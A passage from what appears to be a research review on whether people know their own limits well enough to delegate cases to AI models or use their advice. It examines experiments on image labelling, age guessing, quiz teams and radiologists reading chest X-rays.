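Researchers can also measure meta-knowledge from what people do. For each image, Fügener and colleagues compared the share of people who delegated it with the share of a separate group who classified it correctly. If everyone delegated exactly the images they would get wrong, the delegation rate would equal the error rate, and a line plotting delegation against accuracy would have a slope of −1. In their first study, the slope for the easier images was −0.54. When one of these images was 10 percentage points easier than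 another, the share of people who delegated it was about 5 points lower.

A shallow slope could mean that people don't know what they find hard, or that they know but would rather not use the model. The slope can also change even if self-knowledge stays the same. In the second study, Fügener and colleagues taught one group a rule for when to delegate. On the easier images, this group's slope was −1.61, compared with −0.59 for people who hadn't learnt the rule. Yet the two groups' certainty ratings followed difficulty almost equally closely.

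The slope can be broken into two steps. Comparing certainty with accuracy shows whether people know what they find hard, and comparing delegation with certainty shows whether they act on that knowledge. *Knowing (Not) to Know* also asked people how confident they were in the AI on each loan, as well as in themselves, which shows whether someone kept a loan because they trusted their own judgement or because they doubted the AI's.

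It also had people make predictions for the cases they delegated. These predictions are needed to tell whether people delegated cases they would have got right. But they earned no bonus, so people may have tried less hard on them, which would make their delegation choices look better than they were.

Both papers usually define a hard case as one that other people got wrong. *Knowing (Not) to Know* counted a loan as easy if at least 70 per cent of an earlier group had predicted it correctly, and then checked whether participants felt surer about the easy loans. Using other people's results prevents a participant's own lucky guesses from affecting the measure. However, it tests whether people know what is hard for people in general, so a loan officer who is unusually good with farmers' applications, and knows it, would get no credit for deciding them personally.

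### Separating calibration from skill

Calibration is calculated from accuracy, so it is easy to mistake skill for self-knowledge. If everyone were 75 per cent confident whatever their ability, someone who was right 75 per cent of the time would be perfectly calibrated and someone who was right 55 per cent of the time would be 20 points overconfident, although neither would have shown any insight. If the less accurate person then gained more from using a model, only because they had more room to improve, poor calibration would appear to help.

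Caplin and colleagues therefore compare people of equal ability. They measured ability and calibration on photographs that people judged alone, and measured performance on different photographs, for which some participants had an AI's prediction and others didn't. They then estimated

Y = α₀ + α₁A + α₂C + β₀T + β₁AT + β₂CT + error

where Y is accuracy on the second set of photographs and T is 1 for people who had the AI and 0 for those who didn't. The coefficient β₂ shows whether better-calibrated people gained more from the AI than others of the same ability.

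About 80 per cent of participants were overconfident when working alone. If two overconfident people are equally accurate, the better calibrated is the one with lower average confidence. So for most of this sample, β₂ compares less confident people with more confident ones. To show that accurate self-assessment matters, rather than low confidence, researchers would also need to find that, among underconfident people, the more confident ones gain more. Caplin and colleagues estimated the effects of overconfidence and underconfidence separately and found no significant difference, but they had too few underconfident participants for a good test.

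Holding ability constant also requires measuring it well. Each person's score came from only 80 photographs, so for someone whose true accuracy is 65 per cent, chance alone gives the score a standard error of about five percentage points. Adjusting for such a noisy score removes only some of the effect of true ability. Because calibration is related to ability, the remaining effect could make calibration appear to matter even if it didn't.

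Caplin and colleagues checked for this in two ways. If calibration were standing in for ability, it should have predicted accuracy even among people who never saw the AI, and it didn't. They also split the 80 photographs at random into two sets and used people's scores on one set to correct for the noise in their scores on the other, repeating this for 10,000 splits. Luck on one set shouldn't carry over to the other, so what the two scores share should mostly reflect the person. The estimated effect of calibration grew after this correction.

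### The Dunning–Kruger effect

The most famous claim about self-knowledge has a similar weakness. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the people who did worst on tests overestimated themselves most. On a test of logical reasoning, the bottom quarter scored around the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 68th. Kruger and Dunning argued that the skills needed to do a task well are also needed to recognise a bad performance.

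Some of this pattern would appear even if everyone had the same skill and the same self-knowledge. Suppose they all deserve 70 marks and expect 70, but luck spreads their scores between 60 and 80. Those who score 60 will seem to have overestimated themselves by 10 marks, and those who score 80 will seem to have underestimated themselves by 10. This is regression to the mean, and it arises because researchers use the same score, which is partly luck, both to classify people as unskilled and to measure how wrong they were about themselves.

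To rule out regression to the mean as the reason less skilled people overestimate themselves more, researchers can measure skill on one set of questions and the error in self-assessment on another. *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) did this with 151 students and graduates, using 48 visual reasoning puzzles to measure skill and 90 to measure the error. Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more, with a correlation between skill and overestimation of −0.57 when people guessed their rank and −0.43 when they guessed their score.

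The Dunning–Kruger effect needn't involve any difference in insight between weak and strong performers. If people have only a vague idea of how they compare with others, and most guess that they are somewhat above average, the guess will be badly wrong for the weakest and nearly right for the strong. The scale also limits the possible errors, since someone at the very bottom can't underestimate their rank. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) includes such limits in its account.

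McIntosh and colleagues also asked for confidence after each of the 90 puzzles, which let them test for a difference in insight. Weaker performers were less confident than stronger ones, as they should have been. Their meta-d′ was also lower, but the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ had no clear relation to performance. In a further analysis, the researchers attributed the Dunning–Kruger pattern overwhelmingly to differences in test scores and concluded that it reveals little about self-knowledge.

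Researchers still dispute whether regression to the mean explains Kruger and Dunning's results. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* cites findings from their original paper and later work that count against this explanation. McIntosh and colleagues tested only people who had been to university, so their results may not extend to people with very little skill.

Even if McIntosh and colleagues are right, weaker performers' confidence is a poorer guide to what they should delegate. They may use their evidence as well as stronger performers do, but they have less of it, so their confidence is less effective at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. An unskilled officer would find it harder to choose which files to give the model, even though her ability to assess herself is sound.

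### Why hard tasks make people look overconfident

On a yes-or-no question, confidence can't fall below 50 per cent, because anyone less sure than that would switch to the other answer. If a task is so hard that everyone guesses, half their answers will be right, and any confidence above 50 per cent will count as overconfidence. On a task so easy that nobody makes mistakes, the only possible error in confidence is underconfidence. Part of the link between difficulty and overconfidence therefore comes from the scale itself. People may also be worse judges of themselves on hard questions, as Fügener and colleagues note, citing a 1997 study by Pulford and Colman.

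This makes it risky to compare overconfidence across tasks. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, real estate agents who saw no explanation of the AI overestimated their accuracy by 43 percentage points, and the equivalent group of finance and insurance workers by 12. The gap could come from the tasks rather than from poorer self-knowledge among the estate agents. They had to price an apartment to within 10 per cent and succeeded about one time in nine, whereas the finance workers had to say whether a borrower had repaid, which a coin toss would get right half the time.

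Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing people on the same cases and leaving out very easy and very hard ones. In the second of two pilot studies, Caplin and colleagues dropped photographs that more than 90 per cent or fewer than 20 per cent of people judged correctly. The remaining set could still include photographs that most people got wrong, such as one of a 17-year-old who looks 25, and these make almost anyone look overconfident. The average overconfidence they found, about 11 percentage points, therefore depends partly on which photographs they chose.

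Rahnev advises keeping difficulty constant where possible, because mixing easy and hard cases can inflate scores for self-knowledge. People can then do well just by noticing which cases look hard. But a loan officer's files vary in difficulty, and noticing which ones look hard is a sensible way to decide which to delegate. A test that keeps difficulty constant may therefore underestimate how well she could divide her real files with a model.

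## Why do people who are willing to use a model still delegate the wrong cases?

People delegate badly partly because they can't always tell which cases they will get wrong, and partly because the cases that make them unsure are often hard for the model too. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Andreas Fügener, Jörn Grahl, Alok Gupta and Wolfgang Ketter began in 2018. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), they attributed poor delegation to a lack of meta-knowledge and rejected algorithm aversion as the cause. Their data only partly support the first claim, and the second needs some qualification.

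### People, a classifier and 100 photographs

The task was to choose the correct label for a photograph from ten options. The researchers used 100 pictures of animals and everyday objects from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Each label came with 13 example pictures, so someone looking at a poodle could compare it with other poodles, boxers, Siberian huskies and so on. The model, a neural network called Inception v3 that had learnt from ImageNet's photographs, labelled 77 of the 100 correctly.

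In the first study, 449 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled all the images. One group worked alone, and another could press a button to delegate an image to the classifier. This group learnt at the start how accurate the classifier was, but nobody found out during the task whether an answer was right. Each correct answer earned five cents.

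| Who decided | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the classifier | 74.0% |
| Classifier alone | 77.0% |
| Classifier that could delegate to people (inversion) | 87.0% |
| Ceiling | 89.9% |

The ceiling counts an image as correct if either the person or the classifier got it right. People who could delegate had about 18 points to gain over working alone, but they gained just over two, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12). They also did worse than if they had delegated every image, which would have taken no self-knowledge.

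### How the researchers simulated inversion

The 146 people in the inversion group labelled all 100 images without help, just like the people working alone. Fügener and colleagues then simulated the classifier's delegation by pairing each person with the classifier. They counted the person's answer if the classifier's confidence in its best guess was below 71.7 per cent, the average accuracy of people working alone. Otherwise they counted the classifier's answer.

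Only three of the 146 pairs scored below the classifier alone, so even people who were poor at the task usually improved the result. The exact threshold hardly mattered, since any threshold from 65 to 81 per cent gave an average accuracy above 84 per cent. The classifier's average confidence was 76.9 per cent, almost equal to its accuracy, but the method depended on the classifier's resolution rather than its calibration.

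Results might differ if the classifier actually delegated images to people. They would see only the images it was unsure of, and might try harder because they knew they were needed, or tire of seeing so many difficult images.

The classifier also seems to have picked from all 1,000 of its labels, while people chose from a shortlist of ten. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), an early version of the paper, reported that the correct label was among the classifier's five best guesses for 94 per cent of the images. With the same shortlist, the classifier would probably have made fewer mistakes, leaving people fewer to correct. Some of the gain from inversion may therefore come from the shortlist rather than from human skill at recognising things.

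### Delegation followed difficulty only on the easy images

The researchers divided the images into easier and harder groups, with the cutoff at 70 per cent accuracy among people working alone. On the 59 easier images, the fitted delegation rate fell from about 16 per cent when three-quarters of the people working alone labelled the image correctly to about 2 per cent when all of them did.

On the 41 harder images, people delegated about 18 per cent of the time, whether one in five people could label the image or three in five. Judging by this measure of difficulty, they chose almost at random which of these images to delegate, even though these were the images on which delegation could have helped most.

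Poor self-knowledge, reluctance to use the classifier, or the lack of a sensible rule could each have produced the flat line. The comparison with inversion couldn't show which, because the researchers gave the classifier a rule but left people to invent their own.

### What happened when people had a rule

In a second study, all 453 participants could delegate images and rated their certainty about each one from 1 to 4. One group received no advice. Another was advised to keep an image only when certain of the answer (a rating of 4) and to delegate the rest. For a third group, the software applied that rule automatically.

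| Group | Images delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Explaining the rule raised accuracy by 1.9 points, which could again be chance (p = 0.21). Enforcing it raised accuracy by 2.7 points, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.048). Neither group did detectably better than the classifier alone.

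People with a rule delegated far more of the harder images, but their choices among those images still didn't follow difficulty. Their certainty ratings had the same pattern. Among the easier images, average certainty rose steeply as the images got easier, but it was nearly level among the harder ones. Fügener and colleagues concluded that people acted consistently on their sense of what was difficult, but that this sense was wrong. In the early version of the paper, they wrote that people kept many hard images because they thought those images were easy.

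### Feedback and blurred images

Feedback did not seem to teach people their limits, since it made almost no difference to how much they delegated or how well they performed. In February 2021 the researchers ran the delegation task again with 289 people and showed half of them, after each image, their own answer, the classifier's and the correct one. The group with feedback scored 54.4 per cent and delegated 12.4 per cent of images, against 53.4 and 12.0 per cent for the group without. The early version of the paper described another feedback experiment, which also led to neither more delegation nor better performance.

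These participants scored about 20 points lower than those in the earlier studies on the same task. The researchers attribute this to careless work on Mechanical Turk during the pandemic. If they are right, the experiment is a weak test of whether feedback teaches people anything, since people who aren't paying attention to the images are unlikely to study the corrections.

In a further experiment, the researchers lowered the resolution of the images to test whether inversion would still work on images harder than those the classifier had trained on. The classifier's accuracy fell from 77 to 54 per cent. People working alone scored 48.1 per cent, and people who could delegate scored 51.2 per cent, although they delegated only 7.6 per cent of images. Simulated inversion reached about 63 per cent with a threshold of 50 per cent. That was the best threshold the researchers tried, so the figure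 slightly overstates the method's performance, but inversion beat both the people and the classifier at every threshold below 95 per cent.

According to the 2022 abstract, people "did not benefit from delegation to the AI", which is probably a little too strong. The option to delegate raised accuracy by about two points in the first experiment and three in this one. Neither result was significant alone, but roughly pooling them gives a gain of 2.6 points, give or take about two. People seem to have benefited, but they got only a small part of the possible gain.

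### Was it reluctance after all?

Most of the evidence against algorithm aversion as the explanation comes from the second study. People delegated more often the less certain they were, whether or not they had been taught the rule. Once they knew the rule, they delegated more than twice as many images. The group that was free to ignore the rule delegated about as much as the group that had to follow it. People who disliked the classifier would surely have delegated less.

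This rules out a strong aversion, but a milder reluctance is harder to exclude. Without advice, half the people in the second study delegated no more than eight images in 100, although people working alone got about 28 wrong. In the 2021 feedback experiment, participants got barely half the images right and could have got about 77 in 100 right by delegating everything, yet half the participants delegated one image at most. Carelessness doesn't explain this very well, because delegating was no more work than choosing a label.

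Overconfidence could explain why some people did not delegate every image. Someone who believes she labels 85 per cent of images correctly has no reason to delegate them all to a classifier that gets 77 per cent right. This would also be a failure of meta-knowledge, but of calibration rather than resolution. Others may have kept images because they felt they were being paid to label them. Comparing each person's estimate of their own score with the classifier's accuracy would help to separate these explanations.

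Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that attitudes do affect delegation. *Calibrating Users' Mental Models for Delegation to AI* (Taudien, Fuegener and colleagues, 2022) first described an experiment in which 560 people could delegate images to an AI. *Enhancing AI Use*, a fuller report of the experiment, found that people who liked to be in control and preferred doing things themselves delegated less, while people who trusted the AI delegated more. The trust questions were about what the AI had been like, so some of that trust may have come from using it. A liking for control is more likely to have come first, and it is unrelated to a person's ability to label images.

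### How much did people know?

Fügener and colleagues' own figures show that people had some self-knowledge. In the group without advice, these were the success rates on the images people chose to keep:

| Stated certainty | Correct |
|---|---|
| 1 (uncertain) | 43% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 (certain) | 87% |

People who learnt the rule also seem to have chosen which images to delegate better than chance. They delegated 34 per cent of the images and scored 76.7 per cent. Judging by how people did alone in the first study, they would have scored about 73.5 per cent if they had delegated the same share at random.

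There are at least two possible ways to reconcile this with the flat line for hard images. People's ratings may have mostly distinguished easy images from hard ones and failed within the hard group. The table mixes both kinds, so it can't rule that out. The flat line also comes from averages for each image, which can hide what individuals know. Suppose half of people recognise an Alaskan malamute in one photograph, and nearly everyone confidently mistakes the dog in a second photograph for a husky. For the malamute, those who know the breed are sure and right, and the rest are unsure and wrong. The second photograph gets fewer correct answers but higher average certainty, even though each person's certainty about the malamute matched whether they were right.

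A fairer test would measure whether each person was right more often when more certain, using only the hard images. If so, people judged their own accuracy better than the flat line suggests, and a few deceptive images caused the problem.

The success rates in the table also leave out the images people delegated. If people delegated the images they felt worst about within each level of certainty, then they were more likely to be right about the 1s and 2s they kept than the ones they delegated, and the true success rates at those levels were lower. People's self-knowledge would then be better than the table implies. Nobody can check this, because people didn't label the images they delegated.

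The four-point scale probably also hid some information. In the group where the software enforced the rule, people gave two-thirds of the images a rating of 4. If they were right on 87 per cent of those, they gave the highest rating to about nine wrong answers in every 100 images, and no rule based on the ratings could have caught them. That is nearly a third of the mistakes people made when working alone. A percentage scale might have separated "fairly sure" from "certain" for some of these images, but it wouldn't have helped where people were certain and wrong.

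### The classifier found the same images hard

People's mistakes overlap with the classifier's, which limits the gain from delegation regardless of self-knowledge. In the first study, the classifier was right on about 82 per cent of the images that the average person got right, but only about 64 per cent of those the average person got wrong. The ceiling was 89.9 per cent, whereas it would have been about 93.5 per cent if the mistakes had been unrelated.

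We can estimate the classifier's accuracy on the images people were unsure about. The group with the enforced rule kept 66.5 per cent of images and scored 77.5 per cent overall. If they got 87 per cent of the kept images right, as the group without advice did at the same rating, they contributed about 58 correct answers per 100 images. The classifier then contributed about 20 from the other 33.5, a success rate of only 59 per cent. The researchers suspected that some people overstated their certainty to keep images. If that lowered the group's accuracy on kept images to 83 per cent, the classifier's rate on the rest would be 67 per cent, still well below its usual 77 per cent.

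If the classifier had labelled 77 per cent of those images correctly, the group would have scored between 81 and 84 per cent and comfortably beaten it. So much of the disappointing result probably came from delegating images that the classifier couldn't label reliably either. The rule may also have been at fault, because it called for delegating images that people rated 3, which they labelled correctly about 68 per cent of the time. The classifier may have been no better on many of these, and people who had heard only its average accuracy couldn't know which ones.

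Self-knowledge still matters. People fell far short of the ceiling, which already allows for the overlap between their mistakes and the model's. If someone had delegated exactly the images they would have got wrong, the model would have corrected almost two-thirds of them.

### When people do well on images

Other researchers have found near-ideal results with pictures from the same collection. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) asked 132 people to sort 256 photographs, distorted by varying amounts of visual noise, into 16 broad categories such as bear, car, clock and oven. On three-quarters of the images, people could see a classifier's suggestions, shaded to show its confidence, and after every image they saw the correct answer. People did better with the classifier than without it, even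 when it was less accurate than they were. They came close to the score they would have had if every image that either they or the classifier got right had counted as correct.

But participants in this study were taking advice, and they could see the classifier's confidence and learn from feedback how it tended to perform. Those advantages may explain much of the difference, but the type of difficulty probably matters too. Anyone can see when a picture is too noisy to make out, whereas a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar breed looks easy to someone who doesn't know that two breeds look alike. The researchers suggest that their participants did well partly because people are experts on everyday objects and know how good they are at recognising them. If so, the lack of meta-knowledge that Fügener and colleagues found occurs mainly in tasks where people don't know which distinctions they are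 missing.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues also found that the classifier did poorly on the images people were unsure about, the same overlap that limited the gain from delegation.

### Knowing the model

The experiment with 560 people tested whether telling people more about the model helps them delegate better. If poor self-knowledge were their only problem, this information wouldn't help much. Participants either saw the AI's confidence before deciding whether to delegate, found out afterwards whether it had been right, got both kinds of information, or got neither. In the main version of the task, they labelled each image themselves, then chose whether to let the AI's answer replace theirs.

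People who saw neither the AI's results nor its confidence delegated 19.5 per cent of images. Seeing only the results lowered this to 17.5 per cent, seeing only the confidence raised it to 25 per cent, and seeing both raised it to 29.2 per cent. *Enhancing AI Use* also measured how much people's delegation used the AI's complementary strengths. Confidence alone didn't clearly improve this, results alone made it worse, and the two together improved it. The benefit of the combination was clear only in the second 50 images, presumably because people needed time to learn how reliable the AI's confidence was.

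So ignorance of the model was part of the problem, which fits Biswas and colleagues' finding that beliefs about an AI's accuracy influence delegation at least as much as self-confidence does. The evidence isn't completely conclusive, though, because someone who sees that an AI is only 40 per cent confident about a picture may also infer that the picture is difficult and reconsider their own answer.

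### Who delegates well?

Averages also hide large differences between people. In the second study's group without advice, a quarter of participants delegated at most one image and another quarter delegated 20 or more. In *Exploring User Heterogeneity in Human Delegation Behavior towards AI*, Fuegener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) ran a laboratory experiment in which people labelled 50 images alone and another 50 with the option to delegate. They sorted participants into four types, which differed in how well they performed, how much they delegated and how accurately they assessed themselves. A training course or interface designed for the average person may therefore suit few people, because someone who delegates almost nothing needs different help from someone who delegates a third of their cases but chooses the wrong ones.

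Skill may change how much self-knowledge a person needs. Taudien, Walzner and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself*, measured people's metacognitive efficiency (their self-knowledge after allowing for skill) and then gave them AI advice. Better performers needed higher efficiency to improve with the AI's help. This is plausible because a person who gets 60 cases in 100 right has many mistakes for a model to correct and can gain even from fairly indiscriminate use of it, while a person who gets 90 right has only ten mistakes to find and 90 correct answers to spoil. But the study was exploratory, had only 51 participants, and used a measure that is unstable from one day to the next. It also tested advice taking, so we don't yet know whether the same holds for delegation.

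### Newer models and expert users

Inception v3 is from the mid-2010s, and image models have improved a great deal since, so the percentages in Fügener and colleagues' studies don't show what people should delegate today. If a classifier got 95 per cent of the images right, including 95 per cent of the ones people felt certain about, people who followed the rule as before would score about five percentage points lower than if they had delegated everything. As the model improves, fewer cases are worth keeping, and people have to identify them by their own confidence.

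In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players, who formed nine teams and drafted language-model agents as teammates. On some questions an AI could buzz in and answer by itself, and a wrong answer could lose the team points and its chance at the question. Teams couldn't check the answer first, but between questions they could mute an AI for the rest of the game. The AIs were wrong on 29.4 per cent of their buzzes and the human players on 20 per cent.

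Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on throughout. They captured 79 per cent of the gain possible with advance knowledge of how every question would go. The exception was a strong team that muted too readily and lost points its AIs would have won. The best predictor of muting was the AI's recent accuracy. Teams muted later than was ideal in 73 per cent of cases, by which time the AI might already have lost them points. They muted too early in 18 per cent of cases, by an average of almost ten questions.

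These players delegated far better than the people on Mechanical Turk, but their decision was easier. They saw the AI succeed or fail, and they had to judge only whether to keep using it, not which questions to give it. A team could do that well by watching its AI, without knowing much about its own players' limits.

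## Do people who know their own limits gain more from algorithmic advice?

People with an accurate view of their own ability seem to gain a little more from a model's advice than equally skilled people without one. The best evidence is an age-guessing experiment by Caplin and colleagues, published in Management Science in 2026. The evidence from professionals is weaker, and neither source shows that improving people's self-knowledge would make advice more useful to them.

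### Guessing ages with a model's help

The researchers asked 732 participants to judge whether the people in 160 photographs were over 21. They randomly chose 493 participants to see a model's estimate on half the photographs, while the other 239 worked alone throughout. The people photographed were aged 16 to 19 or 23 to 26, so many were hard to classify. Participants who saw the estimates knew that the model was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

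The model's estimates raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5 to 72.4 per cent. People who were less accurate on their own gained more, as one would expect, since they had more mistakes to correct. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better (a typical difference between participants) gained 1.4 points more, a fifth of the average gain.

The regression gives these estimates for people one standard deviation above or below average in ability and in calibration:

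| | Correct alone | Correct with the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability, well calibrated | 62.2% | 71.9% | 9.7 |
| Low ability, poorly calibrated | 61.8% | 68.8% | 7.0 |
| High ability, well calibrated | 70.1% | 75.5% | 5.4 |
| High ability, poorly calibrated | 69.8% | 72.4% | 2.6 |

*Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, highlights the gain of nearly 10 points in the top row. That figure is a prediction for a hypothetical person. Such people may be uncommon, because people with low ability also tended to be poorly calibrated.

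In every row, the person with the model's help does worse than the model, which was right about 76 per cent of the time. In the experiment itself, 68 per cent of the people who had its help would have done better by copying it every time. Even the people who gained most from the advice could have gained about four points more that way.

Caplin and colleagues also measured ability by how well people ranked the over-21s above the under-21s, and calibration by how far people's stated probabilities had to be stretched or shrunk to match the truth. On these measures, calibration affected the gain from advice about as much as ability did.

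### How overconfident and underconfident people lose

Seeing the model's estimate raised people's accuracy from 70 to about 84 per cent when the model was right, and lowered it from 53 to about 36 per cent when the model was wrong. People gained overall because the model was right about three times as often as it was wrong.

Overconfident people lose by rejecting good advice. When the model was right, people gained 2.5 points less from it for each standard deviation of extra net confidence (average confidence minus accuracy). Underconfident people should lose by following bad advice, but the evidence for this is weaker. When the model was wrong, people lost 1.9 points less for each standard deviation of extra net confidence, but with a standard error of 1.3, that difference could easily be chance. In the loan example, an overconfident officer would approve applicants whom the model had correctly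 marked as bad risks, while an underconfident one would turn away good clients because the model had misjudged them.

Given how often the model was right, people with an extra standard deviation of net confidence lost about 1.9 more points by rejecting good advice and about 0.5 fewer by following bad advice. The net loss of about 1.5 points is roughly the size of the effect that Caplin and colleagues attribute to calibration, which strengthens the suspicion that they were mostly measuring the benefit of lower confidence.

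The model was more accurate than about 94 per cent of people working alone. Nearly anyone would have done better by trusting it more, including someone who wrongly believed she was bad at guessing ages. People also had little ability to correct the model's mistakes, because those working alone did barely better than chance on the photographs it got wrong. A fairer test would use a model that was less accurate than many of its users. Low confidence would then hurt the users who were more accurate than the model, while accurate self-knowledge should still help them.

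### What perfect self-knowledge might do to inequality

Caplin and colleagues also estimated how self-knowledge affects the gap between strong and weak performers. They measured the gap by the interquartile range, which here is the difference in predicted accuracy between the person a quarter of the way from the top and the person a quarter of the way from the bottom. These are the results in percentage points:

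| | People as they were | Everyone perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 5.84 | 5.80 |
| With the model | 3.86 | 2.30 |

The model's advice reduced the gap by 34 per cent. With perfect calibration as well, the gap would fall by 61 per cent. Calibration narrowed it further because the people with the most to gain from advice were also among the worst calibrated. Without the model, calibration made almost no difference, since knowing how good you are at guessing ages doesn't make you better at it.

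The right-hand column is simulated. The researchers used their regression to predict each person's accuracy, then predicted it again with everyone's calibration score set to perfect. The simulation assumes that calibration causes the larger gains and that the relationship stays linear up to perfect calibration, which few participants came near.

A smaller gap also doesn't show people are using a model well. If everyone had copied the model on every photograph, the gap would have disappeared, and most people would have scored higher.

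### Is self-knowledge the cause?

Because the researchers randomly assigned the model's help, we can be confident that it caused the average gain of 6.9 points. They did not randomly assign how well calibrated people were. Someone who is comfortable with percentages may be good at both stating her own confidence and interpreting a model's estimate of 70 per cent. She would be well calibrated and would use advice well, but neither would have caused the other.

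Caplin and colleagues ruled out some alternative explanations of this kind. The effect of calibration stayed at 1.4 points after they adjusted for participants' scores on a short test of abstract reasoning. Adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity, birthplace and language didn't change it either. They did not test participants' understanding of probabilities, which seems the most likely remaining explanation.

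INFORMS nevertheless advises managers to start by "Helping Staff Understand Their Own Strengths and Weaknesses". To test whether that would work, researchers need to change people's calibration and see whether they then use advice better. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) found that calibration can be changed in people learning to recognise cancerous blood cells. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Ma and colleagues in which exercises to correct people's self-confidence could improve their use of advice but weren't enough on their own.

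### Radiologists and an AI that beat most of them

People are rarely paid to judge strangers' ages, so few participants can have had much idea how good they were at it. Professionals, by contrast, have had years to find out what they are good at. For the largest experiment of this kind on experts, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

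The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. For each possible finding, such as fluid or an enlarged heart, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would treat it or follow it up. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers counted a judgement as correct if it agreed with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

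The AI saw only the X-ray but was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Yet its predictions didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, and only 48 per cent did better with its help. Clinical histories did help, so the radiologists could make good use of some kinds of extra information.

The radiologists took account of the AI's predictions, moving their own about 18 per cent closer to them. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when it was unsure. They also helped when the radiologist had been unsure, and did harm when she had been confident that a finding was absent. This suggests that the radiologists' confidence was informative and that the AI's predictions led them to abandon judgements that were usually right.

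Some of that last pattern may be regression to the mean, since a radiologist who was unusually sure about an X-ray the first time will tend to be less sure the second time, with or without an AI. The pattern for the AI's confidence doesn't have this problem.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to two mistakes. First, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. When its prediction alone would have multiplied the odds of disease by four, they multiplied them by only about 1.4. Second, they treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own reading of the same image, an error called correlation neglect. The first mistake alone would only have reduced the benefit of the advice, but because the radiologists also double-counted shared evidence, an unsure AI could push them in the wrong direction.

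Better calibration might not fix this. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their analysis after converting each radiologist's stated probabilities into the actual frequency of disease, and found the same pattern.

The researchers also calculated how a hospital should divide X-rays between radiologists and the AI if radiologists kept using the AI this way. For one common finding, the AI alone should decide roughly half the cases, even if missing a diagnosis were extremely harmful. Radiologists should decide the rest, mostly without seeing the AI's predictions.

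### Do better-calibrated radiologists gain more?

The experiment's data are public as Collab-CXR. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used results from 140 of the participants to look for traits that predict who benefits. They found that a radiologist's skill without the AI was a poor predictor. The relationship between skill and benefit largely disappeared when they measured the two on separate cases, because the relationship they saw when using the same cases was mostly regression to the mean.

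Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, took up the question with all 227 radiologists. Martin, who is also a co-author of the age-guessing study, measured accuracy and calibration without the AI, then tested whether they predicted the change in accuracy with it. Like Yu and colleagues, Martin measured these traits on different cases from the benefit. The table shows how the gain from the AI changed, in percentage points, for each standard deviation of a trait:

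| Traits in the analysis | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −0.34 (p = 0.052) | |
| Calibration only | | −0.01 (p = 0.96) |
| Both | −0.69 (p = 0.005) | +0.49 (p = 0.026) |

Calibration predicted how much radiologists gained from the AI only among radiologists of similar accuracy. This is probably because more accurate radiologists tended to be better calibrated (the coefficients imply a correlation of roughly 0.7) but also had fewer mistakes for the AI to correct. In a comparison that ignores accuracy, their smaller room for improvement would cancel out the benefit of using the AI better.

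Controlling for accuracy is reasonable, because the claim is about what self-knowledge adds to skill. But because the result depends on this control, a hospital would have no reason to expect a larger gain from giving the AI only to its best-calibrated radiologists than from giving it to the same number chosen at random. A footnote in Agarwal and colleagues' paper cites Martin for the finding that better-calibrated radiologists gain more, but doesn't mention that this holds only among radiologists of similar accuracy.

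The effect is also small. Half a percentage point is one more correct judgement in about 200, or one for every 13 or 14 patients, since each X-ray has 15 possible findings. But the average gain was only 0.52 points, from 90.1 to 90.6 per cent, so calibration accounts for a large share of a modest benefit. Accuracy started high partly because many of the findings are uncommon, so a radiologist can usually be right by ruling them out.

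Martin reports many variations on the analysis. The estimate was positive throughout, but often too uncertain to rule out chance:

| Analysis | Radiologists | Extra gain from calibration | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 227 | 0.49 | 0.026 |
| Every radiologist counts equally | 227 | 0.50 | 0.054 |
| Calibration measured separately at each level of probability | 227 | 0.36 | 0.238 |
| Different cases with and without the AI | 159 | 0.48 | 0.174 |
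| Same cases, seen weeks apart | 33 | 0.15 | 0.302 |
| Same cases, always with the AI second | 35 | 0.81 | 0.009 |

The last three rows are the three designs that Agarwal and colleagues used. The result was clearest in the second-smallest group, where radiologists read every X-ray alone and then again with the AI. Their improvement could have come from the second look as well as from the AI, and well-calibrated radiologists may be better at revising their first readings.

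Martin did not preregister the analysis and changed it between versions. An earlier version, from June 2026, covered only 68 radiologists and treated each finding as a separate observation. Because the p-value is 0.026 and there are many reasonable ways to analyze the data, the result might not replicate.

As in the age-guessing study, it's also unclear whether accurate self-knowledge or just modesty helped the radiologists. When Martin replaced calibration with net confidence, more confident radiologists gained 0.34 points less, but this could be chance (p = 0.12). The estimates for calibration and net confidence are too imprecise to show which matters more.

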